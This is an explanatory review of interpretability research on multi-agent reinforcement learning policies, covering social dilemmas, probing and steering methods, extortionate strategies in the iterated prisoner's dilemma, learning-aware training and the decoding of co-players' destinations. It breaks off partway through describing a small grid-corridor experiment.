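# Interpreting neural network policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what cooperative and selfish behaviour looks like inside the network

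## Games, policies and the ways to look inside a network

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains two or more agents by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent is usually a program that controls one player in a simulated game. At every step, an agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that the agent collects more reward over time. Agents trained this way come to help, wait for, exploit or block one another, although nobody wrote rules telling them to. Whatever produces this behaviour is encoded in thousands or even billions of weights, and a small body of research now tries to interpret them.

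### Policies and how agents learn them

Training adjusts an agent's policy. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) calls the policy a "strategy" and describes it as a mapping from the agent's history of observations to probabilities over its possible actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes this mapping.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained networks small enough to describe in full. Their agents move around a two-dimensional grid, and each sees a window of 16 by 21 squares in three colour channels, or 1,008 numbers, which feed into a first layer of 32 units. Each unit, or artificial neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the unit's activation. A second layer of 32 units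 does the same with the first layer's outputs, and a last layer produces eight numbers, one for each action: four directions to step in, two to turn in, firing a beam, and standing still. Each number estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the long run if it takes that action now, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. During training it also makes random moves to explore, constantly at first and one time in ten by the end. Other algorithms train the network to output action probabilities directly.

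A network like this responds only to what is in view. If a co-player, meaning any other agent in the same game, friend or rival, steps outside the window, nothing in the network records that it was ever there. Recurrent networks solve this by carrying a set of activations, the hidden state, from one time step to the next. In Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, the step looks in essence like this:

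*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *u*ₜ₋₁)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *o* the current observation, *u* the agent's own last action, and *f* a learned function. Anything the agent retains about a co-player it can no longer see must be in *h*, so the hidden state is an obvious place to look for it.

Training works by correcting estimates. Write *Q*(*o*, *a*) for the network's estimate of the long-run reward for action *a* given observation *o*. After the agent acts, receives reward *r* and sees a new observation *o*′, the rule that Leibo and colleagues use is

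*Q*(*o*, *a*) ← *Q*(*o*, *a*) + *α* [ *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*o*, *a*) ]

The error in brackets is the reward just received plus the best estimate from the new position, minus the old estimate. The learning rate *α* sets how much each error changes the estimate. The discount factor *γ* sets how much future rewards count. At the default of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value.

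When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each can change as the others learn. An action that earned reward early in training may stop earning it once the co-player has learned to dodge. Leibo and colleagues do not correct for this. Their agents are independent learners, each of which treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about how the other learns. Many later systems use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the training algorithm has access to the full state of the game but each agent acts only on its own observations after training.

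Agents may also share parameters, which means that several agents use the same weights but each feeds in its own observations. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most common methods in the field and suggest that it can be seen as a form of communication through the network's internal representations. Sharing parameters also makes it harder to compare two agents' internal activations, because similarities may come from the shared weights rather than from the agents' interaction in the game.

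### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is its co-player's.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
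|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting therefore gives the agent a higher reward whatever the co-player does. The co-player has the same rewards, so two agents who each reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

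Leibo and colleagues define social dilemmas in terms of four payoffs: *R*, the reward for mutual cooperation (here 3); *P*, the punishment for mutual defection (1); *S*, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0); and *T*, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5). A game is a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and either *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*. The condition 2*R* > *T* + *S* ensures that two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Here, each would earn 5 over two rounds instead of 6. Leibo and colleagues use 4 for *T* in their own table instead of 5, and both values satisfy the conditions.

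The last two inequalities correspond to different motives for defecting. If *T* > *R*, an agent may defect out of greed, and if *P* > *S*, it may defect out of fear that the other agent will. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. Chicken has only greed, because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents. Stag Hunt has only fear, because each hunter does best by cooperating if the other does too.

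### Coordination against cooperation

Cooperating is a single move in the payoff table, but in a game that lasts a thousand steps, the agent has to learn a whole policy that amounts to cooperation or defection. The two games that Leibo and colleagues built show that the cooperative policy is not always the one that takes account of the other player.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set number of frames. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues therefore used the rate of firing as their measure of defection. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce or where being hit removed an agent for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful.

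In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are present. The wolves cooperated in two ways. Some first found each other and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues built payoff tables for games like these by taking policies from training conditions that had produced cooperation and from conditions that had produced defection, pairing them in every combination, and averaging the rewards in each cell. Most of the Gathering tables that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas as well as Chicken and Stag Hunt, so the two games can have the same type of payoff table.

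Changing the size of the networks affected the two games differently. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, whereas other changes to the agents, such as a longer time horizon, shifted behaviour in the same direction in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on which behaviour requires more coordination, meaning that an agent must fit its actions to those of a co-player. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples peacefully while paying almost no attention to the other agent, but hitting a moving rival with a beam requires a great deal of attention. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but a pack hunter cannot. A larger network therefore helps with the harder skill, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

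This is an inference from behaviour and from two network sizes; the experiments did not examine activations. But it fits what the tasks demand, since an agent needs detailed information about a co-player's position and heading whether it is hunting with that player or shooting at it. Finding this information inside a network therefore shows that the agent may be coordinating with someone, but not whether it is cooperating.

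### Methods of inspection

Six families of methods recur in this research. The example for most of them is a Gathering agent that sometimes fires at its rival.

Attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributes to an output. One method blanks out one pixel at a time and measures how far the estimate for "fire" drops. On an image, the scores form a saliency map. If the brightest patch is on the rival rather than the apples, the choice to fire depended on where the rival stood. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that saliency maps are the usual choice among methods that explain an action by the importance of its inputs, though they suit only agents that see images. Poupart and colleagues warn that saliency maps have inherent shortcomings and that interpretability methods in general can produce illusions.

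A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some fact about the game. For example, a researcher might record the second layer's activations over many episodes, note at each step whether the rival is facing the agent, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict this. If the probe succeeds on new episodes, the activations contain the fact in a simple form. Careful researchers also fit the same probe to the raw observations, because the network may just be passing along information that was already easy to read from its input.

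Ablation means disabling units, typically by fixing them at zero or at their average value, and observing how the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent still collects apples after losing four units but its beam now misses, those units contribute to aiming. This result needs to be compared with the effect of disabling four randomly chosen units, since disabling any four units may make an agent clumsier.

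Steering adds to the activations instead of taking away. The experimenter picks a direction *v*, often the average activation in one kind of situation minus the average in another, and replaces *h* with *h* + *cv* while the agent plays, where *c* sets the strength. If *v* is the average during firing minus the average during peaceful picking, a positive *c* should make the agent more aggressive and a negative *c* less so. Poupart and colleagues point to work in which steering pushed an agent towards different goals. They also propose that steering could strengthen traits such as cooperativeness in groups of agents, but this has not yet been shown.

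Concept bottlenecks have to be added before training. The designer inserts a layer that must express the situation in named quantities, such as "distance to rival" or "rival is facing me", and the policy chooses actions from that layer alone. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, the action values are *Q* = *f*(*g*(*h*)), where *g* turns the hidden state into concepts and *f* turns concepts into values. (Unusually, the network in their own system learns its concepts, and the researchers work out afterwards what they mean.) Researchers can overwrite a concept during play and see which agents' scores fall. Grupen's doctoral thesis at Cornell, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), illustrates this with a toy game in which two agents must pull the right levers in the right order, after which one of them chooses a door for a further reward. If the other agent is given a false belief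 about the colour of the correct lever, the door-chooser's score should fall as well, which would show that the door-chooser depends on the other agent. The known weakness is concept leakage, where information that none of the named concepts cover gets through the bottleneck.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns features without being given named concepts. It rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty that keeps all but a few features at zero at any one time. In its common form, it minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*Σ|*f*ᵢ|, where *h* is the original activation vector, *ĥ* is the vector rebuilt from the features, the *f*ᵢ are the strengths of the features, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A researcher then looks at the moments when a given feature is active and tries to identify what they have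 in common. For example, a feature might be active only when the rival is about to reach the last apple. The label the researcher gives the feature is a guess that must be tested separately.

### Four claims, and how far research has got

A finding from any of these methods can support claims of quite different strength. In rising order:

1. The information is present. Someone with access to the activations can recover a given fact about the game or the co-player.
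2. The policy uses it. Changing that information inside the network changes what the agent does, in the way one would predict.
3. The finding holds with new co-players. The same units, directions or features do the same work when the agent meets players it never trained with.
4. The agent acts for a given end. It behaves as it does in order to bring about a particular outcome, such as a joint gain or a rival's loss.

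The claim about ends does not follow from the other three, since one and the same mechanism can serve different ends.

Researchers have tested even the weaker claims in only a handful of multi-agent games. Poupart and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability was "anecdotal" in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning, and cited six papers. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues had earlier called the subject "under-investigated" in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. They attributed this to a shortage of tools and to the difficulty of interpreting several agents over time, which grows combinatorially.

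Later publications describe much the same situation in milder terms. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, say that explainability research in multi-agent settings "remains limited" and list nine papers. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that most existing methods address centralised MARL and work poorly for agents that act while uncertain about one another. There is now enough work on cooperative MARL for a survey, *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, which also notes the lack of a unified framework. The survey by Saulières covers explainable reinforcement learning as a whole but includes no papers after 2024. Of 238 papers, only 55 compared their method with another on explainability, and only 55 ran a study with users. None of the needs it lists for future work concerns games with several agents.

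"Anecdotal" is probably too harsh by now for work on explaining agents in general, but it still seems fair for work that looks inside the network. Most of the papers that Wai and colleagues list explain agents from the outside, for instance by estimating each agent's contribution to the team's score or by graphing what it does in which situation. Their own system needs no activations and condenses recorded actions into short scripts of who does what and when. Agents that followed the scripts reached 93% of the original policy's performance.

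## Strategies that can be read off directly: the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Some policies contain so few numbers that interpreting them takes no special method. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two agents play the same game repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. If an agent remembers only the previous round, its entire policy is five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible combinations of moves in the previous round.

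In the table below, the agent's own move comes first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and its co-player defected.

| Policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). The two policies differ only after DC and DD. After DC, when the player has just exploited a cooperator, tit for tat goes back to cooperating, while win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting. After DD, two tit-for-tat players keep defecting, while two win-stay lose-shift players both cooperate in the next round.

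### Extortion behind a friendly cooperation rate

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found policies of this kind that secure an unfair share of the rewards. One of them cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. Press and Dyson leave out the opening move because they compare long-run average scores.

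Suppose this agent meets a co-player that always cooperates. Only CC and DC can then occur. If *x* is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates, in the long run

*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 7/11. The agent earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the remaining 4/11, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Its co-player earns 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Mutual defection would have given each of them 1. Measured from there, the agent gains 30/11 and the co-player 10/11, so the agent takes exactly three times the co-player's surplus.

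The extortionate agent cooperates 64% of the time here. An agent that ignored its co-player and cooperated at random with probability 7/11 would have the same cooperation rate, and both players would get the same scores. The outcomes would differ if the co-player stopped cooperating. Constant defection would raise the co-player's average score from 1.91 to 3.55 against the random agent, but would lower it to 1 against the extortionate agent, which never cooperates after DD. A reader can see this threat in the four conditional probabilities but not in the cooperation rate.

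The three-to-one split holds against every co-player, and some simple bookkeeping explains why. Over a long game, the agent's cooperation rate comes out the same whether one counts its moves in each round or in the round after. Write *v* for the long-run share of rounds with a given outcome and *p* for the agent's probability of cooperating after it. Then

*v*(CC)[*p*(CC) − 1] + *v*(CD)[*p*(CD) − 1] + *v*(DC)*p*(DC) + *v*(DD)*p*(DD) = 0

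For the extortion policy, the coefficients of the four shares are −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. Each equals 1/26 of the difference between the agent's surplus over 1 and three times the co-player's surplus: 2 − 6 = −4 after CC, −1 − 12 = −13 after CD, 4 + 3 = 7 after DC, and 0 after DD. The equation therefore forces the agent's average surplus to equal three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson derive this from a determinant that equals zero, so they call such policies zero-determinant strategies.

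The designer can choose an extortion factor other than 3. With a factor of 1, the same formula has tit for tat as one of its solutions, so fair reciprocity and extortion belong to one family of policies. If the factor is very large, the co-player's best score falls towards 1 and it has almost no reason to cooperate.

Whether extortion succeeds depends on how the co-player responds. Press and Dyson distinguish an "evolutionary" co-player, which just adjusts its policy to raise its own score, from one with a theory of mind, which considers that the agent might change its policy in response. The evolutionary player gives in. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, it moved in small steps towards higher scores, and all ten plotted runs ended with the agent scoring 3.94 and the co-player 1.59. They had no proof that this always happens. A player with a theory of mind can refuse, which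 lowers both scores, in the hope of better terms.

People can also give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long enough and the human players knew they were playing a computer. Independent learners resemble the evolutionary player because they do not reason about how the other agent will react.

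### Reading the table out of a trained network

If a network receives only the last round as input, a researcher can feed it all five possible inputs and record the output probability for each. These five numbers describe the policy completely, however many weights the network has.

To test a recurrent network's strategy, the researcher resets the hidden state, feeds in an invented game round by round, including the agent's own supposed moves, and records the probability of cooperation at the end. Logs of real games are less useful because the histories in them depend on the agent's own policy. Two tit-for-tat agents never reach CD or DD, for example, so their logs don't show how they would react to a defection. Two policies that agree in training may differ in exactly the situations that training never reached.

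The researcher then keeps the last round fixed and varies the earlier ones. If the output hardly changes, the agent effectively uses one round of memory and the table is a fair description. Each entry is an average over different histories if the output changes a lot. Checking every history soon becomes impossible, since ten rounds already allow more than a million.

For an agent with a long memory, a table estimated from play describes a pairing of two agents rather than the agent alone. Press and Dyson proved that when one player remembers a single round, a co-player with a longer memory gets the same long-run scores as it would with some one-round policy. That equivalent policy is the longer one averaged over everything the first player has forgotten. The average weights each older history by how often it arises against this particular player, so the five numbers in the table change when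 the player does.

The choice of histories also limits what a probe can show. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 100 prisoner's dilemma prompts with constructed histories to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. A probe identified which of two kinds of history a prompt contained with perfect accuracy at every layer. Every history was uniform, however, which made the two kinds separable by construction, and the paper makes no claim that the model can keep track of a mixed sequence. The model's preferred answer was also to defect on all 100 prompts. The opponent's past moves were present in the activations, but they made no difference to which move the model ranked first. (The underlying probabilities may still have shifted.)

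### What learning-aware training produced

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained policies that consisted of nothing but the five probabilities, so the strategies could be read off at the end. Their payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when one agent exploited the other. The comparison was with naive learners, another name for independent learners. Each changes its parameters *θ*₁ to increase its expected return *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), taking its co-player's parameters *θ*₂ as given. The new method, LOLA, increases

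*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η* ∇*V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here Δ*θ*₂ is the step that the co-player would take if it were a naive learner with learning rate *η*, and the gradient is with respect to *θ*₂. Because this step depends on *θ*₁, the agent can influence what its co-player learns. If the agent cooperates more after the co-player has cooperated, the co-player's next learning step moves towards cooperation, which benefits the agent. A naive learner's update does not include this benefit.

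After 50 training runs with each method, Foerster and colleagues plotted the probability of cooperating in each situation. Pairs of naive learners defected in every situation. Most pairs of LOLA agents played tit for tat, cooperating at the start and after any round in which the other had cooperated. The average reward per round was −1.06 for LOLA pairs and −1.98 for naive pairs. Foerster and colleagues give the probability of tit for tat as 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning, but the 20.8% cannot mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, because the average reward for naive pairs would then have been about −1.8.

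The agents were rewarded only for their own payoffs, and no one had programmed reciprocity into them. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, counts LOLA among the first general learning methods to discover tit for tat. It also describes LOLA as inconsistent, because each LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is naive even when the co-player is another LOLA agent.

The results of one pairing were an early hint that LOLA was doing something other than learning to be fair. When a LOLA agent trained against a naive learner, it averaged a payoff of −1.28 and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Mutual defection gives each player −2, so the LOLA agent's gain over that baseline was a little over one and a half times its co-player's.

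Foerster and colleagues also tried LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. The policies were now recurrent networks with 32 hidden units. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. This shows that behaviour changed, but a cooperation rate doesn't show whether an agent would retaliate, forgive or extort. Nor could that be read from the policy directly, because a recurrent network can't be written as a five-number table.

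### Why two extortioners can end up cooperating

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, returned to five-number policies to explain LOLA's success. They trained learning-aware agents to maximise their reward over a naive co-player's whole learning period, and these agents learned to extort the co-player.

The evidence for extortion comes from reading the policies directly. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition requires an exact algebraic relation between the probabilities, which a trained policy will rarely satisfy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore searched for the extortion factor that brought Press and Dyson's formula closest to each learned policy and measured the remaining error. The formula fitted the learned policies from 64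 training runs well and 64 random policies badly.

When two such extortioners then trained against each other, both policies became cooperative. Each agent's policy gave the other an incentive to cooperate more. Neither could exploit the other as it had exploited a naive learner, so the unfair part of its policy no longer increased its reward.

Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate when they trained in groups with both naive and learning-aware co-players, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. To see how the mixed groups escape defection, Meulemans and colleagues computed the direction in which training would push an agent that always defects. Only the agent's probability of cooperating after DC changed, which means that its first step away from pure defection is to reward a naive co-player for having cooperated.

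In another run, they started both agents in a mixed group with tit for tat. The agents drifted away from it because a slightly different policy was faster at teaching naive co-players to cooperate. The agents still cooperated fully with each other, so those games alone would not have revealed the change.

The same analysis accounts for LOLA, which simulates a naive learner that starts from the real co-player's parameters. If LOLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner stays close to the real co-player, which is itself extortionate, and the two agents learn to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated learner moves away from the co-player, and only the incentive to extort remains. Two LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead earned low rewards, as if they had learned to defect unconditionally. But when Meulemans and colleagues froze one of them and trained a new naive learner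 against it, the learner ended up in unfair cooperation, which showed that the agents had been trying to extort each other. Under Press and Dyson's rule, two purely extortionate agents earn no surplus, because if each agent's surplus must be three times the other's, both must be zero.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent networks whose memory spanned 20 successive games of ten rounds each. Naive co-players updated their policies after every game, and the agents were not told which co-players were naive. Agents trained only against naive learners got them to cooperate early in the sequence and exploited that cooperation towards the end. Agents trained in mixed groups cooperated with other learning-aware agents. In a small two-player game about cleaning a shared river, agents trained with this method attacked each other less and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained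 with rival methods. All this evidence is behavioural. Extortion can be read directly from the five-number policies, but Meulemans and colleagues did not look for a counterpart in the activations of the recurrent networks.

### When the agent adapts during the game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the division between naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents are recurrent networks with a hidden state of 128 numbers, and they play games of 100 rounds. Each agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 2 and the other gets −1. An agent plays half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with five randomly drawn probabilities. It can tell which kind of co-player it has only from how the game goes.

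A network trained this way can change its behaviour during a game while its weights stay the same. If two games have the same last round but different earlier rounds, the network may have different hidden states and respond differently. A table indexed by the last round therefore cannot capture its strategy, which depends on how its activations change with the history of the game.

Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic, a standard method, adjusts action probabilities according to whether the result was better or worse than expected. The other algorithm, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement, trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and makes the more rewarding action somewhat more likely. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate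 with each other.

The agents learned to defect instead when Weis and colleagues either told them whom they were facing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed policy, or removed the fixed policies so that agents trained only with another learner. For the predictive algorithm, removing the fixed policies also meant replacing the pretraining data, so the standard algorithm gives the cleaner comparison. Weis and colleagues call these tests ablations, but they removed parts of the training set-up, not units of the network.

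Their explanation is that adapting to a co-player makes an agent vulnerable to extortion. They tested it in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed policies. Within a single game it moved towards the best response to whichever policy it faced.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Because the frozen agent adjusted to whatever paid best, the new agent could make unfair cooperation its best option, just as Press and Dyson's evolutionary player gives in.
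3. They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and the updates to their weights then reinforced this.

In the full training set-up, each agent has to stay adaptable because of the fixed policies, which leaves it open to pressure from other learners. Early in training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later on. The agents mostly defected against fixed policies that did not retaliate as tit for tat does.

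The last stage was less reliable with the standard algorithm. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The extortion may also have worked by a different mechanism. The new agent earned about 1.25 from its frozen co-player, compared with about 0.9 with the predictive algorithm, and Weis and colleagues took its irregular play as a sign that it had found a complex strategy tailored to that one co-player.

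Weis and colleagues report rewards and rates of cooperation, across training and within games, but never examine the hidden state. The staged experiments make a good case that adaptability leads to extortion and extortion to cooperation, but the "inference" in the paper's title is a claim about what happens inside the agent, which they don't test. An agent could adapt well to many fixed policies with a much simpler rule, such as defecting for a few rounds and continuing unless the co-player retaliates, without ever estimating what kind of co-player it had.

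The predictive algorithm leaves less room for this doubt. A linear layer on top of the network predicts the next observation, which includes the co-player's move, and the agent plans with these predictions. By design, then, the network contains information about the co-player and the agent uses it, to the extent that the predictions are good. It remains unknown what form this information takes, and whether the network represents "this is another learner" separately from a forecast of the next few moves. The set-up would suit a direct test, because the experimenters know the five probabilities of every fixed co-player exactly. They could train a probe to recover these probabilities from the hidden state after 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and then swap in a hidden state from a game against a different co-player to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

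*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) comes closer to this with a 14-billion-parameter language model. The model plays against five fixed types of opponent, and its prompt doesn't name the game or the opponent's type. In one illustrated game, the opponent always cooperates. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning in round 14, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to this opponent type and how likely the model was to defect. The probability of defecting rose sharply once the reading for the opponent's type had settled on the correct one. This order is consistent with the model first identifying its opponent and then exploiting that information, but the order of events in a single game doesn't show that the belief causes the defection.

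## Decoding where a co-player is heading

Agents that move around a shared space have reason to track each other's destinations, because an agent that can tell where a co-player is heading can choose a different spot. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked inside trained networks for information about co-players' destinations.

### One landmark for each agent

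Their game has three agents and three landmarks on a flat surface. The reward at every step is

*r* = −Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ − *c*

where *d*ᵢⱼ measures how far agent *j* is from landmark *i*, and *c* counts the collisions. (The paper prints the formula without the first minus sign, which would reward agents for staying away.) The agents do best when each landmark has its own agent and nobody collides. Nobody assigns the landmarks, so the agents have to sort out who goes where.

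Each agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. A network with two layers of 128 units and no memory turns these numbers into accelerations. The training algorithm, MADDPG, uses centralised training with decentralised execution.

After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues froze the agents and recorded another 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. They then trained a separate linear probe for each time step to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would end on. Other probes made the same prediction from the raw observations and from the agent's actions. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

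Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time in the 2018 paper. Matiisen and colleagues (2022), in a peer-reviewed version with the same title, reported 55–80%, with accuracy rising over the episode. Probes on observations and on actions both performed close to chance. The text of both versions reports only that accuracy was lower for the second hidden layer than for the first. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer is used more for choosing the action and so loses some of the information about the other agents.

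### How a layer can beat its own input

The first layer computes its activations from the observations alone, so it can put their information into a form that a linear probe can use, but it can't add new information.

A simplified case with two landmarks on a line shows the difference. The co-player is at position 0, landmark 1 is at 1 and landmark 2 is at 3, so landmark 1 is nearer. It is still nearer if the landmarks move to −1 and −3. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the landmarks' positions plus a constant, and predicts landmark 1 if the result is positive. Moving both landmarks to the other side reverses the sign of the weighted sum, so the probe can be right both times only if the constant is positive. If the landmarks trade places, landmark 2 is nearer on either side, which requires a negative constant, so no linear probe can get all four cases right.

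A hidden layer overcomes this limitation because its units output zero for negative sums. If one unit computes *x* when *x* is positive and another computes −*x* when *x* is negative, their sum is the distance |*x*|. A probe can then subtract one landmark's distance from the other's and choose the nearer one. Matiisen and colleagues also note that a linear decoder cannot represent the distance function.

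Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents learned a transformation that makes the destinations explicit. The evidence that they learned it is weaker than it looks, because a layer with random weights also produces 128 non-linear functions of the input, and a probe might combine those into a rough measure of distance. The researchers compared the hidden layers only with observations and actions, and not with an untrained network of the same shape, which would be the obvious control.

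Above-chance accuracy is also weak evidence in this game that an agent's network encodes where a partner is heading. When the agents cover all three landmarks, an agent's own destination rules out one of the three for each partner. A probe that recovered only the agent's own destination could therefore be right about a partner up to half the time. The higher accuracies late in the episode exceed one half, but the lower ones barely do.

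In the published peer reviews, a reviewer called it "a very big claim" that hidden layers reveal other agents' "intentions", and proposed different wording. Matiisen and colleagues responded with cross-validation and significance tests, and defined an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark. The tests make it very unlikely that the probes' accuracies are due to chance, but they don't show that the network represents a plan. The probes did better than chance even at the first step, which Matiisen and colleagues suggest could come from assuming that each agent goes to the closest landmark. A network that only encodes which landmark is nearest to each co-player would produce much the same result.

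### Partners with a fixed destination

Agents trained in the standard way developed favourite landmarks. A probe can often predict where such an agent is heading by giving the same answer every time, without using the activations. For the probing results above, Matiisen and colleagues therefore used agents whose order was shuffled in every training episode, so that no position in the observation always belonged to the same partner.

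They then tested how much the unshuffled agents depended on their habits by pairing each one with two "Sheldon" agents. A Sheldon agent always goes straight to one fixed landmark, so the two leave a single landmark free. In each cell below, the first number is how often the agent took that landmark when it and its training partners covered all three. The second is how often the group covered all three when the Sheldon agents left only that landmark free.

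| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74%, 65% | 25%, 42% | 1%, 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25%, 28% | 75%, 75% | 0%, 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1%, 5% | 0%, 2% | 99%, 78% |

This group succeeded in 48% of episodes with its training partners. Agent 3 succeeded much more often than that when its favourite landmark was free and almost always failed otherwise, even though it could observe the positions of both Sheldon agents throughout. The agents had largely solved the game by dividing up the landmarks in advance, which leaves an agent little need to work out where the others are going.

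Averaged over five training runs, the unshuffled agents succeeded 55% of the time with their training partners and 31% with Sheldon agents. For shuffled agents, the rates were 43% and 40%. Matiisen and colleagues also trained an ensemble of policies for each position, so that every agent had more varied partners. This raised success with training partners to 61% but left it at 30% with Sheldon agents, because the ensembles still developed favourites.

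In the Sheldon games, Matiisen and colleagues measured only success, not whether their probes could predict the Sheldon agents' destinations. The failures could therefore mean that the information was missing from the activations, or that it was present and the policy didn't use it.

The peer-reviewed conference paper *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same overfitting with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, and Bob must guess the number from her action. Each pair that trains together settles on its own code, so Bob can't reliably read an Alice from another pair. The paper's method uses a separate network to predict a partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion in the cooking game Overcooked, then selects one of several specialised policies based on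 the predictions. The designers built in this link between prediction and behaviour, whereas in an ordinary network researchers have to run experiments to test whether a prediction affects behaviour.

### Three corridors and a failed injection

Calvin Cao (2026) attempted such an experiment in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, including the intervention that Matiisen and colleagues did not try. The experiment is small, and his account is a personal research post without peer review.

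Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and head for goals at the far ends of three corridors. Each agent is penalised for collisions and is told only its own goal, so it can work out the other's goal only by watching it move. The policy is a recurrent network whose hidden state is laid out like the grid, with 32 numbers for each square.

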